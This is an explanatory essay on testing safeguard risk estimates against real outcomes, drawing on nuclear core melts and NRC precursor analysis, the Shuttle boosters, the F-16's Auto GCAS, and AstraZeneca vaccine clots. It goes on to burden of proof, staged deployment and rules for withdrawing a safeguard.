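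### Counting core melts

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident step by step. It estimated the chance of a core melt at an American power station at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

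Whether this refutes the forecast depends on what one counts.

| What to count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | 95% interval | Includes 1 in 20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 | Just |
| The same three and Fermi 1 | 4 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,750 | 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 1,500 | No |
| Only the first 4,000 reactor-years | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 550 | No |
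| Only Fukushima, as a known type of risk | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 590,000 to 1 in 2,700 | Yes |

Benjamin and colleagues use the first and third rows to argue that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the forecast. The rate in the third row is too high because the count stops soon after Chernobyl, and any count that stops just after an accident tends to overstate the rate.

The last row is meant to test only the part of the risk that the study modeled. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate instruments, which the study had not considered, and Chernobyl followed human errors of a kind that such studies left out. For the risk it modeled, the study's forecast was about right. But people who live near a reactor need to know the total risk, including whatever the analysts missed.

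How to count the meltdowns is also disputed. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design unlike those in the study, so a strict test would exclude both it and the running time of similar reactors. Counting reactors instead of accidents raises the total from three to five, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so the usual interval, which assumes independent events, would be too narrow.

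If the forecast of 1 in 20,000 had been correct for all these reactors, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The forecast therefore looks too low, but the record doesn't prove that it was.

Later studies of individual American plants mostly estimated the rate of core melts at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. From 1979 to the end of 2024, about 100 American reactors ran for a total of roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another core melt. At the estimated rates, one would expect between 0.05 and 0.45 melts in that time, so having none was likely under any of these estimates. By the rule of three, the record shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year.

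### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than core melts, so they can test more of a model. In 1978, a committee that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study recommended analysing near misses with the study's methods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program the next year, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident (National Academies, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004).

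The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) explains how analysts use a model of the plant to estimate the probability that an event would have ended in core damage. They mark everything that failed in the event as failed. Everything that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing, because it might not work next time.

Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. If the other generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the crew then has a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time, the chance of both failures is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this chance is above one in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it is 1 in 1,000 or more.

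The first study, *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents*, found 169 precursors among about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. According to an NRC summary, they implied between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's rate. Three events contributed heavily to this estimate: the Three Mile Island accident, an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant and a fire.

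The estimate was controversial, and it did not predict the following decades well. At that rate, American reactors would have had between 8 and 20 core melts in the 4,500 reactor-years after 1979. Reviewers for the NRC had warned that plants change after each event, so probabilities from one period may be of little use for predicting the next.

Later precursors point to a much lower rate. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists 21 significant precursors since Three Mile Island, the last in 2002. Their probabilities of leading to a core melt add up to about 0.11, or one core melt in 40,000 reactor-years. Including smaller precursors would raise this rate somewhat, but it is of the same order as the plant studies' estimates.

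The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the NRC scores near misses with the same kind of model it wants to check. If a model leaves out a route to an accident, an event on that route may get a low score or none. Reyes (2005), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, calls the programme a "partial check" for the models. He reports that the NRC's results differ from those of the plants' owners by no more than 15 to 20%, but models that leave out the same route can still give similar results.

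Near misses are most useful when they reveal a route to failure that people had overlooked or thought unlikely. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. A stuck relief valve was central to the accident at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

NASA had similar warnings before *Challenger* but drew the opposite conclusion. Hot gas had eroded one of the rubber rings in a booster joint to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not meant to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody understood the joint. An analyst using the NRC's method would have asked how likely the erosion was to go deeper next time.

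### Forecasts that did better

The forecast for the Shuttle's booster rockets was more accurate. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. From this record, Feynman reported that with special care a failure rate below 1 in 100 might be possible, but that 1 in 1,000 probably was not. Shuttle launches used 270 boosters, two at a time, and one failed.

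That result falls inside the forecast range, but *Challenger* had already exploded when Feynman published the figures. Only the 220 boosters that flew afterwards, with redesigned joints, are a fair test, and none of them failed. The chance of no failures in 220 would be 11% if 1 in 100 boosters failed and 80% if 1 in 1,000 did, so the boosters may have been safer than the forecast range implied.

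Pessimists can also be wrong. An independent engineer thought the Shuttle's main engines would make 1 or 2 missions in 100 fail, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300. The main engines never caused the loss of a Shuttle. If they had been going to destroy 1 or 2 in 100, the chance of such a record would have been between 7% and 26%. (NASA kept improving the engines, which may explain part of the difference.)

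Famous cases give a misleading picture of how often estimates are wrong. Suppose engineers correctly estimate that each of 100 systems has a 1% chance of a disaster during its working life. About one will have a disaster. Investigators will study the estimate for that system and may well conclude that it was far too low, while nobody looks at the other 99. Benjamin and colleagues chose programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses, so their finding that hidden risks are often four or five times the known ones probably overstates the typical error.

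The ratio of total risk to known risk varied widely among the rockets Benjamin and colleagues studied. It was about ten on early flights of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz, which engineers had developed hurriedly. It was about three for the American Atlas and about one for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket. Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risks afterwards from failure records, so these ratios don't directly test anyone's forecast. But they suggest adding a larger margin for a new, rushed design than for a modified old one. Benjamin and colleagues recommend no margin after about 125 flights with a steady failure rate.

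### Errors about the danger and errors about the safeguard

Judging a safeguard requires separating the base rate from the safeguard's own failures, but most of these forecasts combine them. The estimate for Fukushima may have had the base rate wrong, since a tsunami overwhelmed the plant's defences. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a single accident of this type can't show whether the estimate was wrong or the plant was unlucky.

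The relief valve at Three Mile Island was a safeguard meant to let out excess pressure, but it stayed open and let coolant escape, a failure of commission. In five of the 21 significant precursors since then, a relief or safety valve opened and did not close properly. Supporters of vaccination also underestimated or missed the bowel obstructions after RotaShield and the heart inflammation in the 2003 smallpox campaign.

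At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, either of two circuit breakers should have been able to shut down the reactor automatically. Both failed, and both failed again three days later, because the same part was sticking in each. An operator shut down the reactor by hand both times. Multiplying the two breakers' failure rates would have made even one such event seem nearly impossible.

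Estimates of how often a safeguard fails to act are usually easier to correct than estimates of how often the danger arises, because plants can test their equipment and count the failures. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 accident precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period. But 16 precursors in the last three years of that period involved failed backup generators, which ties the record for any three-year period. Without waiting for an accident, a plant's owner can use such a count to update the estimate of how often its generators fail.

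### Ratios and absolute figures

Comparisons of risk have probably held up better than absolute figures. Two teams' estimates of the danger from the flaw in TCAS version 7.0 differed eightfold, but both teams agreed that airlines should fix it. The NRC's reviewers thought the first precursor data acceptable for ranking events, but advised caution in comparing the data with calculated risks.

A ranking of risks can still be badly wrong if it omits one. Before the accidents, NASA underestimated the risks of both booster failure and debris strikes, so its priorities were wrong as well as its estimate of the total risk. Hamlin blames this for the lack of progress over the first 25 flights.

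Risks missing from a model can distort a safeguard's risk ratio even when they leave its net benefit unchanged. Suppose a model puts the risk of an accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, but causes outside the model add another 4 in 10,000. A safeguard that halves the modelled risk appears to have a risk ratio of 50%. But the total risk falls only from 5 to 4.5 in 10,000, so the true ratio is 90%. The net benefit, 0.5 in 10,000, is still correct as long as the safeguard has no effect on the hidden causes. If it raises the hidden risk by 15%, it adds 0.6 in 10,000, which is more than it removes.

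### Records that would settle the question

To make these estimates testable, developers would have to register them before a system enters service and say exactly what counts as a failure. Someone would then have to follow every system on the register, including those that never make the news. The estimates could be added together and compared with the total number of failures, so the test wouldn't depend on any particular system having an accident.

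Suppose the registered estimates add up to three expected accidents over the period. If the estimates are right, the chance of eight or more accidents is about 1%. If the true rates are five times higher, the expected number is 15, and the chance of seven or fewer is about 2%. So three expected accidents are enough to distinguish good estimates from ones that are five times too low, provided the accidents are independent.

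Testing an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 a year takes 30,000 system-years, or 1,000 systems running for 30 years. An estimate of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million system-years, so it can only be tested against intermediate steps, such as near misses. Some fields can check their estimates much sooner. For example, researchers who forecast how often AI models give rare answers could compare their forecasts with larger samples straight away.

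The NRC already keeps part of such a record. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* offers a public database of every precursor since the programme began, searchable by year, plant and failed equipment. But since 1988 the programme has left out reactor shutdowns in which no safety equipment was lost, because they carry little risk of core damage. Some of those shutdowns are false alarms. A record used to judge whether an automatic shutdown system does more good than harm would have to include them and any harm that followed.

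## Who must prove what, and how to deploy while in doubt

Checking estimates against outcomes can take decades, and people have to decide whether to use a safeguard long before then. Some think its supporters must first show that it is harmless, or very nearly so, while others think they need only show that it passes the test for net benefit.

### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Few would let a surgeon kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save two others. Similarly, someone who dies from a vaccine was healthy before another person gave the injection, while someone who dies of the disease might have died whatever the doctors did.

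The test for net benefit can include this view if the harm the safeguard causes carries an extra weight, w:

p × e × L > w × q × M

With w = 1, all deaths count equally. With w = 10, a safeguard has to prevent more than ten deaths for each one it causes. Demanding proof of harmlessness is like making w infinite. No safeguard can then pass, because nobody can show that q is exactly zero.

People who favour w = 1 argue that a good safeguard lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed. If it cuts each person's chance of death from 9 in a million to 5 in a million, everyone has a reason to want it, even if it causes some of the remaining deaths. The surgeon's patient has no such reason, because everyone knows in advance who will die. But the argument works only if the people exposed to the risk the safeguard creates are the same people whose risk it reduces.

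The stricter view also depends on what counts as acting. Installing a safeguard is an act that may kill someone, but so is removing one that people already rely on. A rule against causing deaths could therefore forbid installing a safeguard and, once it is installed, forbid removing it, on the same evidence.

### Why a fighter's crash protection ranks saving the pilot last

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an American F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first means that the system must not endanger the aircraft or pilot, and the second that it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets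 and keep close formation.

Preventing collisions comes last because of how earlier systems failed. Flying into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Engineers had fitted six warning systems to prevent it, but according to Air Force Magazine, the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, and other pilots ignored them or switched them off because the warnings came too early.

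Suppose one system would save 98% of aircraft if always on, but it interrupts so often that pilots leave it on for only half of their flying, so it saves 49%. Another waits longer before acting and would save only 90%, but pilots leave it on 95% of the time, so it saves about 86%.

To find out how long Auto GCAS should wait before acting, test pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the time between that point and the last possible moment to recover the "nuisance budget". Pilots usually wanted to have about 1.5 seconds left. The engineers set Auto GCAS to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remained, which is too late for most pilots but not for a computer. In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found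 that the lack of false alarms was the main reason they trusted the system. They also warned that pilots who trusted it too much might fly more aggressively.

The "do no harm" requirement also determines what the system should do when its information is doubtful. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that the system switches itself off if it cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is. This design accepts that the system may fail to act when needed, so that it doesn't act wrongly. The ranking can't be absolute, though, because a system that never acted would meet the first two requirements.

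### Putting numbers on "do no harm"

In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) proposed limits for a version of Auto GCAS in light aircraft, adapted from the FAA's guidance on TCAS. The system could fail to do its job up to 10⁻³ times per flight hour. False activations that create a risk of collision would have to be rarer, at no more than 10⁻⁴ per hour near airports and 10⁻⁵ en route. LeClair and colleagues argue that creating a danger is "philosophically" different from failing to remove one.

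Someone who counted all deaths equally would also want a stricter limit on false activations. Suppose a light aircraft without Auto GCAS would fly into the ground once in a million hours, and the system fails to work one time in 1,000. It then fails to prevent one crash in a billion hours. If it also makes a dangerous false activation every 100,000 hours, and pilots fail to recover from one in 100 of those, it causes one crash in ten million hours. It therefore causes a hundred times as many crashes as it fails to prevent, because a false activation can happen on any flight.

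The system in this example prevents about ten crashes for each one it causes. But if pilots failed to recover from more than one false activation in ten, it would cause more crashes than it prevented, even while meeting the proposed en-route limit. LeClair and colleagues therefore require clear alerts and a way for the pilot to disconnect the system immediately. Both measures rely on pilots responding correctly, which Boeing also relied on when it rated the hazard of MCAS.

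Flight tests could not show that a system met these limits. LeClair and colleagues' test programme lasted 61.3 hours. Even with no dangerous false activations, a test of that length would only show that they occur less than about once in 20 hours. Confirming the en-route limit would take 300,000 hours. LeClair and colleagues concluded that simulation was necessary.

### The F-16's record in service

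Auto GCAS entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* gives the highest count of pilots and aircraft saved, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so the counts may differ because one page is older. Either pilot count exceeds the ten lives the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service.

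These saves are unusually good evidence because Auto GCAS acts only when a pilot has almost no time left to recover, so most of the saved aircraft would probably have crashed without it. By contrast, nobody can tell whether the two Southwest aircraft would have been damaged without their load reduction devices.

The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground in more than eight years. That record doesn't confirm the design figure of 98% reliability, because with 12 successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

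Neither Lockheed Martin nor the laboratory mentions an aircraft lost because of Auto GCAS, but both helped develop it and neither page is an accident record. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that a test squadron still tests fixes for problems found in service. If 600 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year for eight years, they flew about a million hours in total. If Auto GCAS caused no accidents in that time, it probably causes fewer than 3 per million hours.

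According to Shapiro, the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a study of accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and doctor, found that the study had counted accidents without dividing them by flying hours. After accounting for flying hours, he found that most deaths in fighters came from flying into the ground. The study's base-rate error had helped to delay the system, and more pilots died in the meantime.

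### The AstraZeneca vaccine at different infection rates

In early 2021 doctors began to report a rare combination of blood clots and low platelet counts after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The UK government's *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people aged under 40* (2021) gives 242 British reports by 28 April, or 10.5 per million first doses (including a few doses not recorded as first or second).

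*Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (Winton Centre, Cambridge University, 2021) compares these clots with the intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. The table gives its figures per 100,000 people. The last column adds the infection rate at which the two numbers are equal.

| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented at 2 infections per 10,000 people a day (UK, March 2021) | At 6 (February) | At 20 (winter peak) | Break-even infections per 10,000 a day |
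|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 | about 3 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 | about 0.6 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 | about 0.2 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 | about 0.08 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 | about 0.03 |

For people in their twenties, the vaccine passed this test at February's infection rate and failed it at March's, though its side effects were the same. On 7 April the government's vaccine advisers, JCVI (2021), recommended a different vaccine for healthy adults under 30 if one was available. By the end of April the infection rate had fallen to about 0.6 per 10,000, according to the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021). That is roughly the break-even rate for people in their thirties, and on 7 May the advisers extended their recommendation to healthy adults in that age group.

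JCVI's *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) made the new advice depend on infections staying low, other vaccines being available and the vaccination programme keeping its pace. If any of these conditions no longer held, people in their thirties should take whichever authorised vaccine they could get.

When other vaccines are available, the alternative is a short wait instead of no protection. At March's infection rate, the vaccine prevented 2.7 / 16, or about 0.17, admissions a week per 100,000 people in their thirties. It caused 0.8 clots in total, so waiting for an equally good vaccine was worthwhile if it took less than about five weeks. At the winter peak, the limit would have been less than four days. For people in their sixties, it was under two days even in March.

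Australia's advisers changed their advice in the other direction. In mid-July 2021, with infections rising in Sydney, ATAGI asked adults under 60 who could not immediately get the Pfizer vaccine to reconsider AstraZeneca's. On 24 July, ATAGI (2021) told all adults in greater Sydney to "strongly consider" any available vaccine. Sydney's recorded cases, which miss some infections, were only about 0.2 per 10,000 people a day up to 11 July, far below the British break-even rate for people in their twenties. The advisers based their advice on where the outbreak was heading, which made sense because protection takes two to three weeks to develop.

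The result of a comparison also depends on which outcomes it counts. The Winton Centre acknowledged that its comparison left out long COVID and protection for other people, and that the benefit would continue after 16 weeks while the risk came only with the injection. The comparison also treated a clot as equal to an admission to intensive care, although a clot was more likely to kill a young adult.

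An Italian study, *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60*, compared deaths instead. For people in their twenties, it estimated that the vaccine would prevent 0.70 deaths for each one it caused, with an interval from 0.27 to 2.11. Because the interval includes 1, neither supporters nor critics can show whether the vaccine prevents more deaths than it causes in this age group. The decision therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof.

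### When one group takes the risk for another

Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues (2021), in *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*, modelled the effects of continuing to use AstraZeneca's vaccine (brand name Vaxzevria) in France between May and September 2021. If all adults were eligible, then among people aged 18 to 29 the vaccine would prevent four COVID-19 deaths and cause 12 deaths from clots. Among people in their thirties, it would prevent six and cause nine. Giving it only to people aged 55 and over would prevent 355 deaths in that group and cause three. The benefit in that group would outweigh the harm even if each death the vaccine caused counted a hundred times as much as one it prevented.

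But restricting the vaccine to older people would raise hospital admissions for COVID-19 from about 38,100 to 42,400. Young adults spread much of the infection, so vaccinating them sooner also protects older people. Someone who adds up everyone's gains and losses might therefore favour vaccinating young adults, even though the vaccine would kill more of them than it saved. The argument that everyone's risk falls does not apply here, because people in their twenties know which group they are in. An F-16 pilot, by contrast, gets both the protection and most of the risk.

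Young adults can still choose to accept a risk for other people's sake, but only if they know about it. A country that asks them to take that risk also has a stronger duty to compensate those who are injured. In April 2026 Heather Hallett, chair of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, called for an end to the rule that people must be 60% disabled to receive a vaccine injury payment, according to Newswav's *Covid inquiry*.

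Harm from a safeguard can also deter people who would benefit from using it. Tran Kiem and colleagues assumed in their model that France would give 100,000 doses of the vaccine a day, but use levelled off at 30,000 to 50,000 as people became reluctant to take it. This is a practical reason to give extra weight to the harms a safeguard causes, even for someone who sees no moral difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one.

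### Doubling the exposures

Both sides can accept a safeguard in stages. Suppose it passes its first n exposures without harm and the next stage adds n more. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/n, so the expected number of harms in the next stage is at most about

n × 3/n = 3

If the next stage is as large as the record so far, the bound is three, whether n is a thousand or a billion. If the next stage is ten times as large, the bound rises to 30. Doubling the record at each stage is slower but quick enough for many purposes, since 20 doublings turn 1,000 exposures into about a billion.

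The average harm is lower than the bound. Suppose people stop at the end of the first stage in which they see any harm. If x harms are expected in the exposures so far, the chance of having seen none is e^(−x), and the next doubling adds another x expected harms. Adding up x × e^(−x) over all the doublings gives an average of about 1.4 harms. This is almost the same whatever the true rate is, because a more dangerous safeguard causes its first harm at an earlier and smaller stage. The calculation assumes that the first stage is too small to cause several harms. If each stage makes total exposures ten times as large, the average is about four harms. If a safeguard harms one in a million exposures, giving it to a billion people at once would cause about 1,000 harms.

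### Where staging fails

The bound assumes that any harm shows up before the next stage begins. British doctors told vaccinated people to watch for symptoms of a clot from about four days to four weeks after the injection. Suppose a harm takes three weeks to appear and the number of people exposed doubles every week. The clean record then covers only an eighth of the people exposed so far, so the bound for the next doubling is 24 harms instead of three. Up to 21 more harms may still appear among people exposed in the last three weeks.

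Staging also gives little protection if a single harm would be a catastrophe. An expected total of three harms may be acceptable if each is an injury, but not if each could kill a million people. And if the same event will trigger a fault in every copy of a safeguard, as with the program that mishandles leap days, every stage may pass safely before all the copies fail at once.

Conditions can also change between stages. Britain vaccinated older people first because COVID-19 was most dangerous to them, but clots were about five times as common among people in their twenties as among those in their sixties. At the rates in the table, half a million people in their sixties would have one clot on average, with a 37% chance of none. The next half-million, if they were in their twenties, would have five or six on average. A similar change occurs when Auto GCAS is adapted for light aircraft, which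 cannot climb as steeply as a fighter. The FAA VAIL Project's version for slower aircraft therefore chooses between at least three manoeuvres, and the F-16's record is weak evidence of whether it will choose correctly.

### Deciding when to stop

Withdrawing a safeguard after the first accident it causes would remove many good safeguards. In the first worked example, the safeguard does more good than harm unless it causes more than 1.8 accidents per million exposures. Its operators could agree in advance to withdraw it if it causes 11 accidents within the first five million exposures. If the true rate is one per million, there is a 1.4% chance that they would withdraw it by mistake. If the rate is four per million, there is a 99% chance that they would withdraw it, typically after fewer than three million exposures.

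A rate of two per million, slightly worse than break-even, would trigger the rule only 42% of the time. Failing to trigger it does little harm, because over five million exposures the safeguard would save 45 people and kill about 50. Agreeing on the number beforehand matters more, because if operators instead ran an ordinary 95% test every week, each test would be another chance to remove a good safeguard by accident.

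The rule also depends on people reporting the accidents. If they report only half, a safeguard that causes four accidents per million appears to cause two, and the chance of detecting the harm falls from 99% to 42%. The clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine were easier to notice than most side effects because they came with an unusual fall in platelets. Extra heart attacks among older people would have been much harder to distinguish from ordinary ones.

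A stopping rule based only on accidents will be wrong if the base rate changes, because the same number of accidents may be too many when the danger becomes rarer. The British advice dealt with this by naming the conditions it relied on, including the infection rate.

### What the power to withdraw is worth

Suppose the safeguard in the first worked example is equally likely to cause no accidents or four per million exposures. Over ten million exposures, it saves 90 people and kills either none or 200. The average is 100 deaths, more than the 90 people saved, so a government that had to choose once and for all should reject it.

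The government should try the safeguard if it can withdraw it after a million exposures. In the good case, the gain is still 90 lives. In the bad case, the safeguard will have saved nine people and killed 20 by then, and there is a 98% chance that at least one accident will have revealed the problem. Allowing for the 2% chance of missing it, the expected gain is about 39 lives. The evidence is the same in both versions, but a safeguard that people can monitor and remove needs less proof before it is deployed.

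Some safeguards are easier to remove than others. An F-16 pilot can switch Auto GCAS off in flight. A health service can stop giving a vaccine on the day it decides to, but it can't undo the doses already given. Airlines can't simply remove the load reduction device from a LEAP-1B, because the engine's lighter parts rely on it.
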